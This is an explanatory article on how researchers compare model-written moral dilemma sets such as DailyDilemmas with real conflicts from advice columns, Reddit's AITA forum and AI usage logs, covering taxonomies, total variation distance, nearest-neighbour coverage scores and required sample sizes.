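# Real-life dilemmas from advice forums and AI usage logs as a yardstick for model-written dilemma sets

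## Model-written dilemmas and the real conflicts they are compared with

People ask AI assistants what to do when two things they care about conflict, and the advice usually favours one of them. To find out which values a language model (the program that produces an assistant's text) tends to favour, researchers give it dilemmas and record its choices. Another language model has often written these dilemmas, so some researchers check them against real conflicts taken from letters to advice columns, internet forum posts and questions put to AI assistants.

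A value conflict is a situation in which acting on one value means giving up some of another. For instance, a guest may dislike the dinner a friend has cooked. Eating it would honour the friend's care, but refusing it would be honest. This example comes from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a collection of 1,360 everyday situations that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for testing other models. A collection of dilemmas that a language model writes to test or train other models is called a synthetic dilemma set.

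### Why models write the dilemmas

One reason to use a model is that it can write far more dilemmas than a research team could by hand. Chiu and colleagues took short descriptions of everyday actions from an earlier dataset of social norms and had GPT-4 turn each one into a dilemma with a background, a complication and a question that allows two answers. GPT-4 then described what could go wrong after either choice and listed the people affected and the values at stake. This produced more than 50,000 dilemmas.

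Researchers can also control the content of model-written dilemmas. The instructions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) have a slot for the moral principles being tested, and they tell the model to include several people with opposed interests and several constraints, such as a law or a deadline. Three models wrote 600 dilemmas this way. The benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a grid with four axes: the moral tension, the social relationship, the area of life and a complicating factor. A model writes dilemmas for combinations of the four, which keeps them from all repeating the same story with different names. Three other models then judge each dilemma, and the researchers keep only those on which the judges disagree enough.

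The last reason is privacy. People who post their troubles on Reddit, a large site of discussion forums, seldom know what researchers will do with their posts. Chiu and colleagues see avoiding this problem as an advantage of model-written dilemmas.

But this control also limits which conflicts appear. The instructions with the slot for principles also call for generic names and places to avoid cultural or geographical references, so a conflict that makes sense only in a particular culture is unlikely to appear. A grid guarantees variety only along its own axes. A filter that keeps only dilemmas on which models give different answers removes any on which models give the same answer but people are torn.

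Readers cannot find these gaps by looking at the finished set alone. Chiu and colleagues dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of their dilemmas, which left 301 values. Some of the dropped values may be rare in life too, while others may be rare only in GPT-4's writing, and the remaining dilemmas do not show which. Over-representation is just as hard to judge. When the team sorted the values by moral foundations theory, a psychological scheme with a handful of basic moral concerns, fairness was the most common, appearing in 35% of dilemmas. They interpreted this as a preference of GPT-4's. But 35% is too high only if fairness is at stake less often in daily life, and checking that requires a second collection of dilemmas from an outside source.

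### Support, weights and coverage

Researchers compare the synthetic set with an outside collection of real conflicts and their frequencies, called the reference distribution. Its support is the list of kinds of conflict that occur in it, however rarely, and its weights are how often each kind occurs. Coverage is the share of the reference distribution that has a counterpart in the synthetic set. To count any of this, researchers first need a taxonomy, a list of categories for sorting the dilemmas or the values.

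A model-written set can contain the same kinds of dilemmas as a real one but in different proportions. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 letters from people unsure whether to tell the truth, and a model writes 100 dilemmas on the same theme. The last column shows how often a second model, the one being tested, recommends telling the truth.

| Kind of conflict | Real letters | Synthetic dilemmas | Tested model recommends the truth |
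|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the family | 70 | 10 | 20% |
| Money between friends | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Mistakes at work | 10 | 70 | 90% |

All three kinds occur in both the synthetic set and the real letters, so coverage is complete. But the tested model recommends telling the truth in 75% of the synthetic dilemmas and 33% of the real letters. A researcher with only the synthetic set would conclude that the model strongly favors honesty, which is not how it responds to most of the letters.

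Leaving one category out of the synthetic set can reduce coverage a little or a lot, depending on how many of the letters fall into that category. Without dilemmas about mistakes at work, the set would still cover 90% of the letters, but without dilemmas about family secrets it would cover only 30%.

Researchers sometimes deliberately ignore how often different kinds of dilemma occur in life. Chiu and colleagues sorted their dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each, so every topic counts equally. The resulting sample is suitable for comparing a model's behaviour across topics, but it can't be used to estimate how the model behaves on an average day.

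### How a lived conflict reaches a dataset

Three kinds of record can serve as the reference distribution. Advice columns in newspapers and magazines print readers' letters, each with a columnist's answer. The columnist or an editor chooses which letters to print.

On judgement forums, people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The best known is Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) collected 369,161 of its posts for *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*.

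Usage logs are stored conversations between people and an AI assistant. They matter here because people now take their troubles to chatbots as well as to one another, as Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth First, Care Second*. The conversations are private, so outsiders mostly learn about them through privacy-preserving analysis, in which a model labels them and people see only totals for large enough groups.

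None of these is a random sample of human conflicts. Someone has to notice a conflict, describe it and send it to a recipient, who has to keep or publish it. Researchers then have to code it (assign it to categories). Each step can favor some kinds of conflict over others.

People who don't notice a moral conflict leave no record of it. How much people notice is hard to establish, because their own estimates seem to be too high. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, asked 581 people how much of their daily interaction touches on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. They also had recordings from 542 other people, who carried a device that switched on at intervals through the day. Coders found moral content in 4.7% of the 50,961 snippets of talk. Among some 112,000 Facebook posts, the share was 2.2%. The units differ, since a conversation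 can be about a moral question even if most short snippets of it have no moral content. The people recorded were also a convenience sample that included cancer patients and the recently separated. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that what people say or write down is a small part of what they think of as their moral life.

The person who posts a dilemma chooses how to describe the conflict. The guest may write about honesty, or about a friend who never asks what anyone likes to eat. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) regard this freedom as a strength of forum posts, because laboratory studies give people a problem that is already framed. It also means that each post gives only one party's framing.

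Advice forums and chatbots each receive some kinds of conflict more than others. AITA accepts only non-violent conflicts, and Yudkin and colleagues concede that its title question may keep out cases that are extreme or plainly wrong. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never post for strangers to judge.

Advice columnists discard most of their mail, and researchers also filter the posts they collect. Nguyen and colleagues downloaded 148,691 AITA posts and kept 108,307, after removing administrative posts and those with fewer than 50 words or fewer than 10 comments. This removes many worthless posts, but also any real conflict that drew little discussion.

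*Coding.* Chen and colleagues took 5,728 posts from four advice forums on Reddit, each already reduced to two options, and had a model name the one core value behind each option in at most four words. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%, so the labels are mostly reasonable. But the data no longer show whether a person had three options, or two good reasons for the same one. Yudkin and colleagues allowed a post to belong to several of their 29 types of dilemma. Human coders labelled 5,090 posts, and a classifier trained on those labels handled the rest, so any systematic error in the classifier carries over into the weights.

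A step that removes the same proportion of every kind of conflict shrinks the record but leaves its weights unchanged. If the step removes a larger proportion of some kinds than of others, the weights shift. If it removes a kind entirely and a synthetic set includes that kind, the model will appear to have invented it.

### The older complaint about invented cases

Psychologists had a version of this argument long before language models. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked people's moral reasoning on a six-stage scale, based on their answers to invented stories. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Women tended to score lower than men. Gilligan (1985), in *In a Different Voice*, suspected that the scale was at fault, because Kohlberg had derived the stages from a study of men only. She interviewed 29 women who were deciding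 whether to continue a pregnancy, and let them define the moral problem themselves before giving them three of Kohlberg's stories. The women spoke of selfishness and responsibility, of whom they would hurt and whom they had to look after, and Kohlberg's scoring did not rank that language highly. She was criticizing Kohlberg's taxonomy as much as his dilemmas.

Gilligan's own collection was also selective. Abortion and pregnancy counselling services had referred the women to her. She had first planned to interview young men facing the military draft, as she recalls in *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”* (2018), but the draft ended in 1973. Abortion, newly legal, also involved a deadline and two mutually exclusive options, a tidier structure than most real conflicts have.

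Wark and Krebs (1996) compared hypothetical and real-life dilemmas. They gave 110 university students Kohlberg's test and also had them discuss two real-life dilemmas, one personal and one impersonal. A student's stage of reasoning varied from dilemma to dilemma. A score on such a test therefore depends in part on which dilemmas it includes. This is the best reason to care about what a dilemma set contains, whether people or models answer it.

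Another kind of invented case soon came to dominate the field. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Philosophers devised these stories to distinguish between moral principles, and psychologists adopted them as test material. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 papers on them in the behavioural sciences since 2000. They objected that the stories are unlike anything people face and may not engage the thinking people use in other situations. When they surveyed undergraduates, 63% admitted to laughing at least a little at the footbridge version. They still saw a use for such cases, whose details an experimenter can easily vary, but did not want researchers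 to rely on them alone.

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) asked 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada, by smartphone five times a day for three days, whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. Of 13,240 reports, 28.9% described such an event. Care and harm accounted for about half of the events and fairness for 14%, which makes the 35% for fairness in GPT-4's dilemmas look high. The comparison is loose because a moral event, such as a kind act, need not involve a conflict. Atari and colleagues add that asking people about morality five times a day may lead them to find more of it.

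*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, which offers a set of dilemmas drawn from historic events, argues that extraordinary situations make better test material than mundane ones. Participants can escape a mundane dilemma by telling themselves that a lost sum of money or an uncomfortable evening will be made good later, but they can't do this with a death. Some evidence also suggests that extremity matters less than critics feared. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which the usual pattern of answers to trolley problems held up when the harm was a lost job or damaged property. Those scenarios were still hypothetical, however, so the result doesn't show how people judge when the job is their own. For AI models, *CLASH* (2025) makes the opposite complaint to Bauman's, that forum posts, crowd workers' stories and model-written dilemmas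 all supply too few high-stakes cases.

The old complaint about invented cases combined two charges, that they are extreme and that they are unrepresentative. Synthetic sets about disliked dinners and broken promises mostly avoid the charge of being extreme. They can still be unrepresentative, because even a thousand plausible domestic quarrels may be a poor sample of the conflicts people have, and researchers disagree about how to settle whether they are. Some would compare them with advice columns and judgement forums, where people describe their own conflicts at length and in their own words. Others prefer usage logs, because they think a test should resemble what people bring to an AI assistant. A third group would not try to match real-world frequencies, since the most informative conflicts for testing a model may be ones that hardly anyone has had.

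## How the gap between a synthetic set and a real record is measured

To measure how far a synthetic set departs from a real record, researchers can sort both into the same taxonomy and compare the share of dilemmas in each category. They can also take real conflicts one at a time and ask people whether the synthetic set contains anything similar. Alternatively, they can use software to measure how similar the texts are and count the real conflicts that have a close match in the synthetic set.

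### Comparing shares

Researchers compare shares by assigning every item in both collections to a category and calculating the percentage of each collection in each category. In the table below, the real shares come from an analysis of requests for personal guidance in a usage log, and the synthetic shares are hypothetical.

| Topic | Real record (%) | Synthetic set (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
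| Health | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Career | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Relationships | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| Finance | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Other | 24 | 15 | 9 |

The differences add up to 76 points. Half of this sum, 38 points or 0.38, is the total variation distance between the two collections. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced item twice, as a surplus in one topic and a shortfall in another. The distance runs from 0, when all the shares agree, to 1, when the collections have no category in common. At 0.38, 38 of every 100 synthetic dilemmas would have to be replaced to make the shares agree. Here all 38 would be relationship dilemmas, but readers can't tell that from the distance alone, so the table is worth publishing with it.

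The distance also limits how misleading a synthetic set can be. If a model treats synthetic and real conflicts of the same kind alike, its average on the synthetic set can differ from its average on the real record by at most the total variation distance times the range between its highest and lowest category. The earlier example of 100 letters about telling the truth reaches this limit. The distance between the letters and the synthetic dilemmas is 0.60, and the model's rate of recommending the truth ranges from 20% to 90% across categories. The limit is therefore 0.60 times 70, or 42 points, which is exactly the gap between 75% and 33%. A large distance shows only that the synthetic set could mislead, because there would have been no gap if the model had given the same advice in every category.

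### Choosing the categories

The distance between the same two collections depends on the taxonomy, and merging categories can reduce it but never increase it. If the table above had only two categories, one for career and finance and one for everything else, the real shares would be 37% and 63% and the synthetic shares 25% and 75%. The distance would fall from 0.38 to 0.12, because the surplus of relationship dilemmas would largely cancel out the missing health dilemmas.

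Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it. Suppose the 12 percentage points for relationship conflicts in the real record consist of 10 for conflicts with relatives and 2 for conflicts with partners, while the synthetic set has 2 for relatives and 48 for partners. Counting relatives and partners as separate categories raises the distance to 0.46. If researchers kept splitting until hardly any two items shared a category, the distance would approach 1 for any pair of collections.

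There is no standard taxonomy of everyday conflicts. Yudkin and colleagues sorted AITA posts into 29 types, while Nguyen and colleagues found 47 topics, in five broader groups, that covered 94% of the posts they studied. A synthetic set could match the forum on the five groups and still differ widely on the 47 topics. Nguyen and colleagues also found that dilemmas often combine two topics, and that some topics occur together more often than others. A set could therefore have the right shares of conflicts about family and about money, but too few family quarrels over money.

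The comparison also depends on which collection the categories come from. The 17 topics in *DailyDilemmas* came from a statistical analysis of the dilemmas that GPT-4 had written. They leave out any kind of conflict that GPT-4 never wrote about, so anyone sorting real posts by these topics would have to put such a conflict in a category where it doesn't belong. Categories taken from the real record avoid this problem, but they may leave out conflicts that only the model writes about.

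### Matching posts to dilemmas by hand

*DailyDilemmas* gives every topic the same share by design, so comparing its topic shares with those of a real record would have been pointless. Chiu and colleagues instead checked whether real conflicts had counterparts in the set.

The researchers compared the dilemmas with posts from r/AITAFiltered, a forum that collects the most controversial AITA posts. They randomly chose 30 posts from between February and May 2024 that they considered suitable. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, to find the three dilemmas closest to each post. This produced 90 pairs, and the researchers themselves judged whether the post and dilemma in each pair were similar.

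A pair counted as similar if it met any one of four criteria:

- The situation or the struggle is alike.
- The dilemma covers at least one of several conflicts in the post.
- The dilemma describes something that the person posting could plausibly face later.
- The dilemma tells a similar story from another person's side, such as the husband's instead of the wife's.

The researchers judged about half of the dilemmas to be similar. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.526, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chiu and colleagues attribute this moderate agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

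The share of posts with at least one similar dilemma is the figure closest to coverage, but the paper doesn't report it. That share can differ from the reported half of dilemmas that were similar. If each post had one good match and two poor ones, only a third of the dilemmas would be similar, but every post would have a counterpart. The paper's other statistics allow a guess at the missing figure. Besides kappa, it gives a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 90.0%, which apparently compare one rater's labels with the other's. All three statistics fit exactly if one rater found a match for 22 of the 30 posts, the other for 20, and both for the same 18, or 60% of the posts. The same proportions among the 90 pairs would also fit, but then each rater would have marked at least two thirds of the pairs as similar, which is hard to reconcile with the reported half.

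Even if this reconstruction is right, 30 posts are too few for a precise estimate. With 18 matches out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so the synthetic set might lack a counterpart for anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of such posts.

In a second check, the researchers searched the comments on five Reddit posts for the values attached to the matched dilemmas, and found 60% of them. This is weak evidence of a match, since words like "respect" and "honest" probably appear under most posts about a quarrel. Five posts are also too few to show which values are usually missing.

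The raters had built the dataset and knew which text was synthetic, and the criteria gave them a good deal of freedom. The comparison would have been stronger with independent raters and a baseline of dilemmas paired with posts at random. A result of 50% would be impressive if raters had called 10% of the random pairs similar, but not if they had called 40% similar.

The check also looks only for synthetic counterparts to real posts, so it involves at most 90 of the 1,360 synthetic dilemmas. Many of the others could describe conflicts that nobody has, and the result would be the same. To find those, researchers would have to start from the synthetic dilemmas and look for matching real posts.

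### Where the seeds came from

The check is also partly circular, because Chiu and colleagues compared AITA posts with dilemmas that partly derive from AITA posts. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas by expanding short descriptions of actions from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), and *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) notes that about 30,000 of the situations in that dataset came from AITA.

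The overlap is only partial. The 30 posts date from 2024, four years after the seed dataset, so none of them could have been a seed. A seed also determines only part of a dilemma. GPT-4 turned "staying at a stable job" into a dilemma about an employee who discovers that a pharmaceutical company is knowingly selling a harmful drug. It turned a seed about phoning ahead to reserve a restaurant table into a dilemma about someone tempted to invent an anniversary to get better service. In both cases, GPT-4 added the conflict between values. The similarity to real posts is therefore somewhat more informative than if GPT-4 had merely paraphrased its seeds.

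The seeds steer the set towards the subjects that people discuss on AITA, so the check can't show whether GPT-4 would have written about the same subjects without the seeds, or whether the set covers conflicts that people don't take to Reddit. Advice columns would not be a fully independent reference either, because *Social Chemistry 101* also includes about 12,000 headlines from the column Dear Abby. A usage log would be a stricter test, since none of the seeds came from one.

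Chiu and colleagues also selected the seeds, preferring actions they could expect people to disagree about, including a group that about half would approve of. This selection and the choice of a forum for controversial posts make a match more likely than it would be for a random conflict from AITA.

### How large the real sample must be

Thirty posts are also too few to reveal which kinds of conflict are missing. If a kind of conflict makes up a share *p* of all real conflicts, a random sample of *n* conflicts contains none of that kind with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

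*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old statistical rule to safety tests, where the rare event is a harmful answer. The exact figures are 299 items for a share of 1% and 2,995 for a share of 0.1%. By the same formula, a sample of 30 posts has a 21% chance of missing a kind of conflict that makes up 5% of a forum.

Large forum datasets easily satisfy the rule. The 369,161 posts that Yudkin and colleagues collected would almost certainly include any kind of conflict that makes up more than one in 100,000 AITA posts. But human coders labelled only 5,090 of them, and any kind that makes up less than about 0.06% of posts has more than a 5% chance of being missing from that sample. A classifier trained on the labelled posts could not learn to recognise a kind that was missing from them.

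Estimating a rare kind's share of the record is much harder than seeing it once. If 3 of 300 letters concern an inheritance, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Seeing every one of several rare kinds is also harder than seeing a particular one. If ten kinds each make up 1% of the record, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including any particular one, but only about a 60% chance of including all ten.

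If a kind of conflict makes up 0.1% of real-life conflicts, a random sample of 1,360 would contain no examples of it about a quarter of the time. Its absence from a synthetic set of that size is therefore weak evidence that the model avoids it.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but dilemmas written from the same template are not. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of items in a cluster and *ρ* measures how alike items in the same cluster are. With clusters of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 items are equivalent to about 158 independent ones.

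### Nearest-neighbour coverage

Nobody can compare thousands of posts with thousands of dilemmas by hand. Software can do it with a score that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, devised for artificial images. An embedding model first turns every item into a point in space. The software then draws a neighbourhood around each real item, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour, and checks whether any synthetic item lies inside. The score is the share of real items for which one does:

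coverage = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 1[at least one *Y*ⱼ lies within distance NNDₖ(*X*ᵢ) of *X*ᵢ]

Here *N* is the number of real items, *X*ᵢ is a real item, *Y*ⱼ is a synthetic item, and NNDₖ(*X*ᵢ) is the distance from *X*ᵢ to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. The bracketed expression counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise. Neighbourhoods are small where real items are dense and large where they are sparse, so common conflicts need a closer match than unusual ones.

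An actual embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but a single line is enough to show the calculation. Suppose five real letters lie at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, and *k* is 2. Of five synthetic dilemmas, one lies at 3 and the other four beyond 40.

| Position of letter | Distance to second-nearest letter | Neighbourhood | Synthetic dilemmas inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 to 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 |
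| 4 | 3 | 1 to 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 to 12 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 to 20 | 0 |

Four of the five letters have a synthetic dilemma in their neighbourhood, so coverage is 0.8.

To interpret this number, one needs to know what a perfect synthetic set would score. Naeem and colleagues worked out the expected coverage when the real and synthetic items are random samples from the same distribution. With *M* synthetic items it is

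1 − [(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k*)] / [(*M* + *N* − 1) × … × (*M* + *N* − *k*)]

If the real and synthetic samples are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution, expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2^*k*. A real item lacks a synthetic neighbour only if its *k* nearest items are all real. Each of those items is equally likely to be real or synthetic, so the chance that all are real is about 1/2^*k*. With *k* = 5, the value that Naeem and colleagues recommend for samples of 10,000, a perfect synthetic set scores about 0.969.

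For the five letters, the formula gives a perfect set a score of 0.83. The synthetic set scored 0.8, although four of its five dilemmas resemble no letter, because the dilemma at 3 lies in four neighbourhoods and counts in each.

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, identified this weakness. When synthetic items are less varied than real ones, a few of them can fall into many real neighbourhoods and raise the score. Embeddings make the problem worse because, in spaces with many dimensions, some points, called hubs, are close to an unusually large number of others. *GICDM* (2026) describes how synthetic hubs inflate coverage. Hubs could also affect the manual method, because the software that picks the closest dilemmas for each post may keep returning the same few.

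Coverage also depends on the size of the synthetic set. Suppose a set is ten times as large as the real record, and nine tenths of it resembles nothing in the record. The remaining tenth is as large as the record, so if it follows the same distribution, the expected coverage at *k* = 5 is 0.97. Since a model can write almost unlimited dilemmas, researchers should draw samples of equal size before they calculate coverage.

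Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of scores on artificial data with known faults, such as a synthetic set that drops nine of ten clusters. Every score failed many of the tests. They concluded that none of the scores could support an absolute statement such as "this set is good", and that users should know which faults each score misses.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) proposes a corrected version called Clipped Coverage. It counts the synthetic items in each neighbourhood, divides the count by *k* and caps the result at 1, so a real item needs *k* synthetic neighbours for full credit. In the example, each of the four covered letters has only one of the two neighbours it needs, so the average falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A further step rescales the score so that 0.7, for instance,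 means the same coverage as a set with 70% good items and 30% useless ones.

*CADMA* (2026) pairs items one to one, so each synthetic item can count for only one real item. The score is the largest number of pairs that the neighbourhoods allow, divided by the number of real items. The five letters score 0.2, because only one synthetic dilemma is near any of them. In tests where the correct coverage was known, the average error was 0.209 for the original score, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for one-to-one pairing. Most of the improvement therefore came from Clipped Coverage, the 2025 correction.

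With one-to-one pairing, the coverage score also reflects differences in topic shares. For example, 100 real and 100 synthetic items with the topic shares from the first table form 62 pairs if any real item can pair with any synthetic item on the same topic. Relationships account for only 12 of those pairs, despite 50 synthetic dilemmas on that topic. The score is 0.62, which is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.38. The original score would be 1, because every topic occurs in the synthetic set. It mostly measures whether the same kinds of dilemma occur in both sets, while one-to-one pairing also accounts for how common each kind is.

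The tests of these corrections used artificial data and photographs. For dilemmas, the measured gap depends much on which texts the embedding model places close together. Two stories about weddings may lie close together even if one is about money and the other about loyalty to a friend. A long, angry Reddit post may lie far from a tidy three-sentence dilemma about the same conflict. Naeem and colleagues found a similar problem with images: embeddings trained on ordinary photographs gave odd results on handwritten digits and sound spectrograms. Rewriting posts and dilemmas in the same short format before embedding them would remove some of the difference in style, but people would still need to check a sample of the matches.

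Some researchers compare how varied two collections are. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares synthetic dilemmas with dilemmas from the literature, using measures such as effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways a set's items differ. The dilemmas from the literature scored slightly higher with all three embedding models, but the confidence intervals overlapped. This suggests that the synthetic set was about as varied. It doesn't show that the two sets contain the same conflicts, since a set about hospitals and a set about schools could be equally varied without sharing any.

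### Comparisons from other kinds of testing

Researchers in other fields also test AI systems on artificial questions, and two comparisons from 2026 set such questions against real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse them, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. The result was nearly the same whether the software compared words or embeddings.

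Part of this gap is unsurprising, because people ask chatbots about many different things and real queries probably resemble one another little too. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries. This is more telling, because they should be closer together if both were good samples of the same harmful requests.

Kaur also points out that ordinary queries may be the wrong reference, because the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with. The same objection could apply to using everyday requests for advice as the reference for a dilemma set meant to test rare but serious conflicts.

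The other comparison is closer to the case of dilemmas, because the synthetic and real questions were meant to serve the same purpose. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot that answers students' questions at a Warsaw university faculty. A Google tool generated 1,851 test questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed to ask. The researchers built their taxonomy from the students' questions and froze it before applying it to the synthetic ones.

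Class schedules were the topic of 27.0% of the real questions and 8.3% of the synthetic ones. For internships, the shares were 2.2% and 9.7%, and for the academic calendar, 7.5% and zero. By the 3/*p* rule, about 40 random questions should be enough to include a topic as common as the academic calendar was in the real set, so its absence from the 1,851 synthetic questions can't be chance.

Kucia and Gawlik summarised the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of shares, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 bit for no overlap. The divergence was 0.203 bits, while the imaginary set in the first table would score 0.14. To see how much of the gap could come from sample size, they repeatedly drew 165 synthetic questions at random and compared them with the full synthetic set. The average divergence was only 0.016 bits. Those samples contained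 93% of the categories in the full synthetic set, so generating more questions added very few new ones.

The researchers tested three search systems on synthetic and real questions, recording how often the right page appeared among the first five results. On the synthetic questions, the systems scored between 82% and 90%, and the most elaborate one scored highest. On the real questions that had a suitable page, all three scored between 53% and 55%, and the most elaborate one took eight times as long as the fastest. Someone relying on the synthetic questions would have chosen a slower system that was no better for students.

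The drop remained after the researchers controlled for topic category, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared, so adjusting the synthetic set to the real topic shares would not have fixed the results. Wording was part of the reason for the drop. Synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and real ones 6.8, and one of the search techniques worked well only on long questions. Dilemma sets could have the same problem if a model gives different advice on a neat summary of a conflict than on one person's rambling account of it, and comparing topic shares would not reveal this.

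## The case for advice columns and judgement forums

People write to advice columns and judgement forums because they have a problem and want an outsider's opinion. No researcher chose the conflict, and no language model wrote it to fit instructions. AITA posts average about 400 words, which leaves room for the history and side issues that a three-sentence dilemma omits. The replies, from strangers or a columnist, also show what other people thought was at stake.

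Another advantage, Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that forum users write for one another, whereas people in a laboratory adjust their moral judgements to what they think the experimenter believes. Forum users may still try to please their readers, but those readers are the people whose opinion they wanted.

### How an AITA post gets its verdict

The title of every post starts with AITA, or with WIBTA ("would I be the asshole?") if the writer hasn't acted yet. Readers comment with their reasons and one of five tags. YTA means that the writer is at fault, NTA that they aren't, ESH that everyone behaved badly, NAH that nobody did, and INFO that the reader needs more details. Readers also vote comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the tag of the highest-scoring comment. In 2019, about 55% of posts were labeled NTA.

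This label can hide a close vote, so researchers often go back to the comments. Yudkin and colleagues weighted each comment by its upvotes and calculated the share of verdicts that were YTA or ESH. The share averaged 31%, and they called a post controversial if its share was between one third and two thirds. This measure shows which conflicts divide people, which a filter based on disagreement between models can only estimate.

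Reddit users' verdicts are a reasonable but far from exact guide to other people's. When 1,227 online workers judged a sample of 5,090 posts, their verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59.

### What people worry they did wrong

Yudkin and colleagues derived their 29 types of dilemma from the posts instead of from a theory of morality. Three of the researchers drafted the list after reading about 400 posts, revised it using another 100, and tried it out on 79 students. The online workers then labelled the 5,090 posts, usually with three or more workers per post. They chose "other", the option for posts that fitted no type, only 0.3% of the time. At least two workers agreed on a type for 88% of the posts. The classifier then extended these labels to the full collection, which dates from April 2018 to July 2021.

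| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly to someone's behaviour or situation | 35.7% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what the other person wants or expects | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
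| Revelation | Caused hurt by telling the truth | 14.3% |
| Private emotion | Felt something inappropriate that nobody else knows about | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Gone back on a commitment | 9.0% |
| Privacy violation | Intruded on someone's privacy | 2.3% |

The shares of all 29 types add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several. Thirteen types each occur in more than 10% of posts, so no short list of moral problems would cover the forum's posts.

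Many of the conflicts are about small things people in a relationship expect of each other. One person took other people's clothes out of the washing machine and didn't hang them up. Another expected his girlfriend to lint-roll his jacket. A model prompted to write moral dilemmas might well leave out such cases.

Forum data also show that the dilemmas people often worry about can differ from the ones others condemn. Relational omissions are among the most common types, but they received the lowest share of negative verdicts, 23.6% on average. Cheating received the highest, 45.3%. Someone who invented dilemmas by listing things that are wrong would probably write too much about cheating and too little about relational omissions, such as saying no to one's mother.

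More than 80% of the posts mention an identifiable relationship, most often with a friend, a mother or a boyfriend. The type of conflict varies with the relationship. Relational omissions are more common in conflicts with mothers, and writers more often ask whether they demand too much when the conflict is with a boyfriend. Reporting someone to an authority is more typical of conflicts with people who aren't close to the writer. Researchers can therefore check whether the types of conflict in a synthetic set vary with the relationship in the same way.

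The percentages are approximate, despite their decimals. In tests on the six broad themes into which the researchers grouped the types, the classifier's scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for a single human rater. That is respectable for such a subjective task. But the researchers set the cut-off for each type to balance missed posts against false alarms, which doesn't guarantee an accurate count of posts of that type. Relational transgression is clearly far more common than privacy violation, but relational omission and unintended harm are only one percentage point apart, so their order could easily be wrong.

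The 29 types also overlap little with moral foundations theory, which Chiu and colleagues used when they found so much fairness in GPT-4's dilemmas. Yudkin and colleagues used a dictionary of moral words to score each post on the theory's foundations. The three fairness types correlated most strongly with the fairness foundation, at 0.20 to 0.29. For relational omission, relational demand, misrepresentation, private emotion, privacy violation and the betrayal of secrets, no correlation with any foundation reached 0.1.

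However, counting words is a crude way to detect a moral concern. Even disputes about fair shares correlate with fairness at only 0.29, so a correlation below 0.1 is weak evidence that a type lies outside the theory. Still, a researcher who compared two collections only by their moral foundations could miss a large difference in how often people let their relatives down.

### Asking people outside the forum

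Reddit's users are younger than the general population, and the forum has its own customs. To find out how much this matters, Yudkin and colleagues ran a second study with a sample of US adults that matched the census. They asked 550 people to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong, and dropped 40 whose answers were too short or came from ChatGPT. Another group of participants sorted the remaining 510 accounts into the same 29 types.

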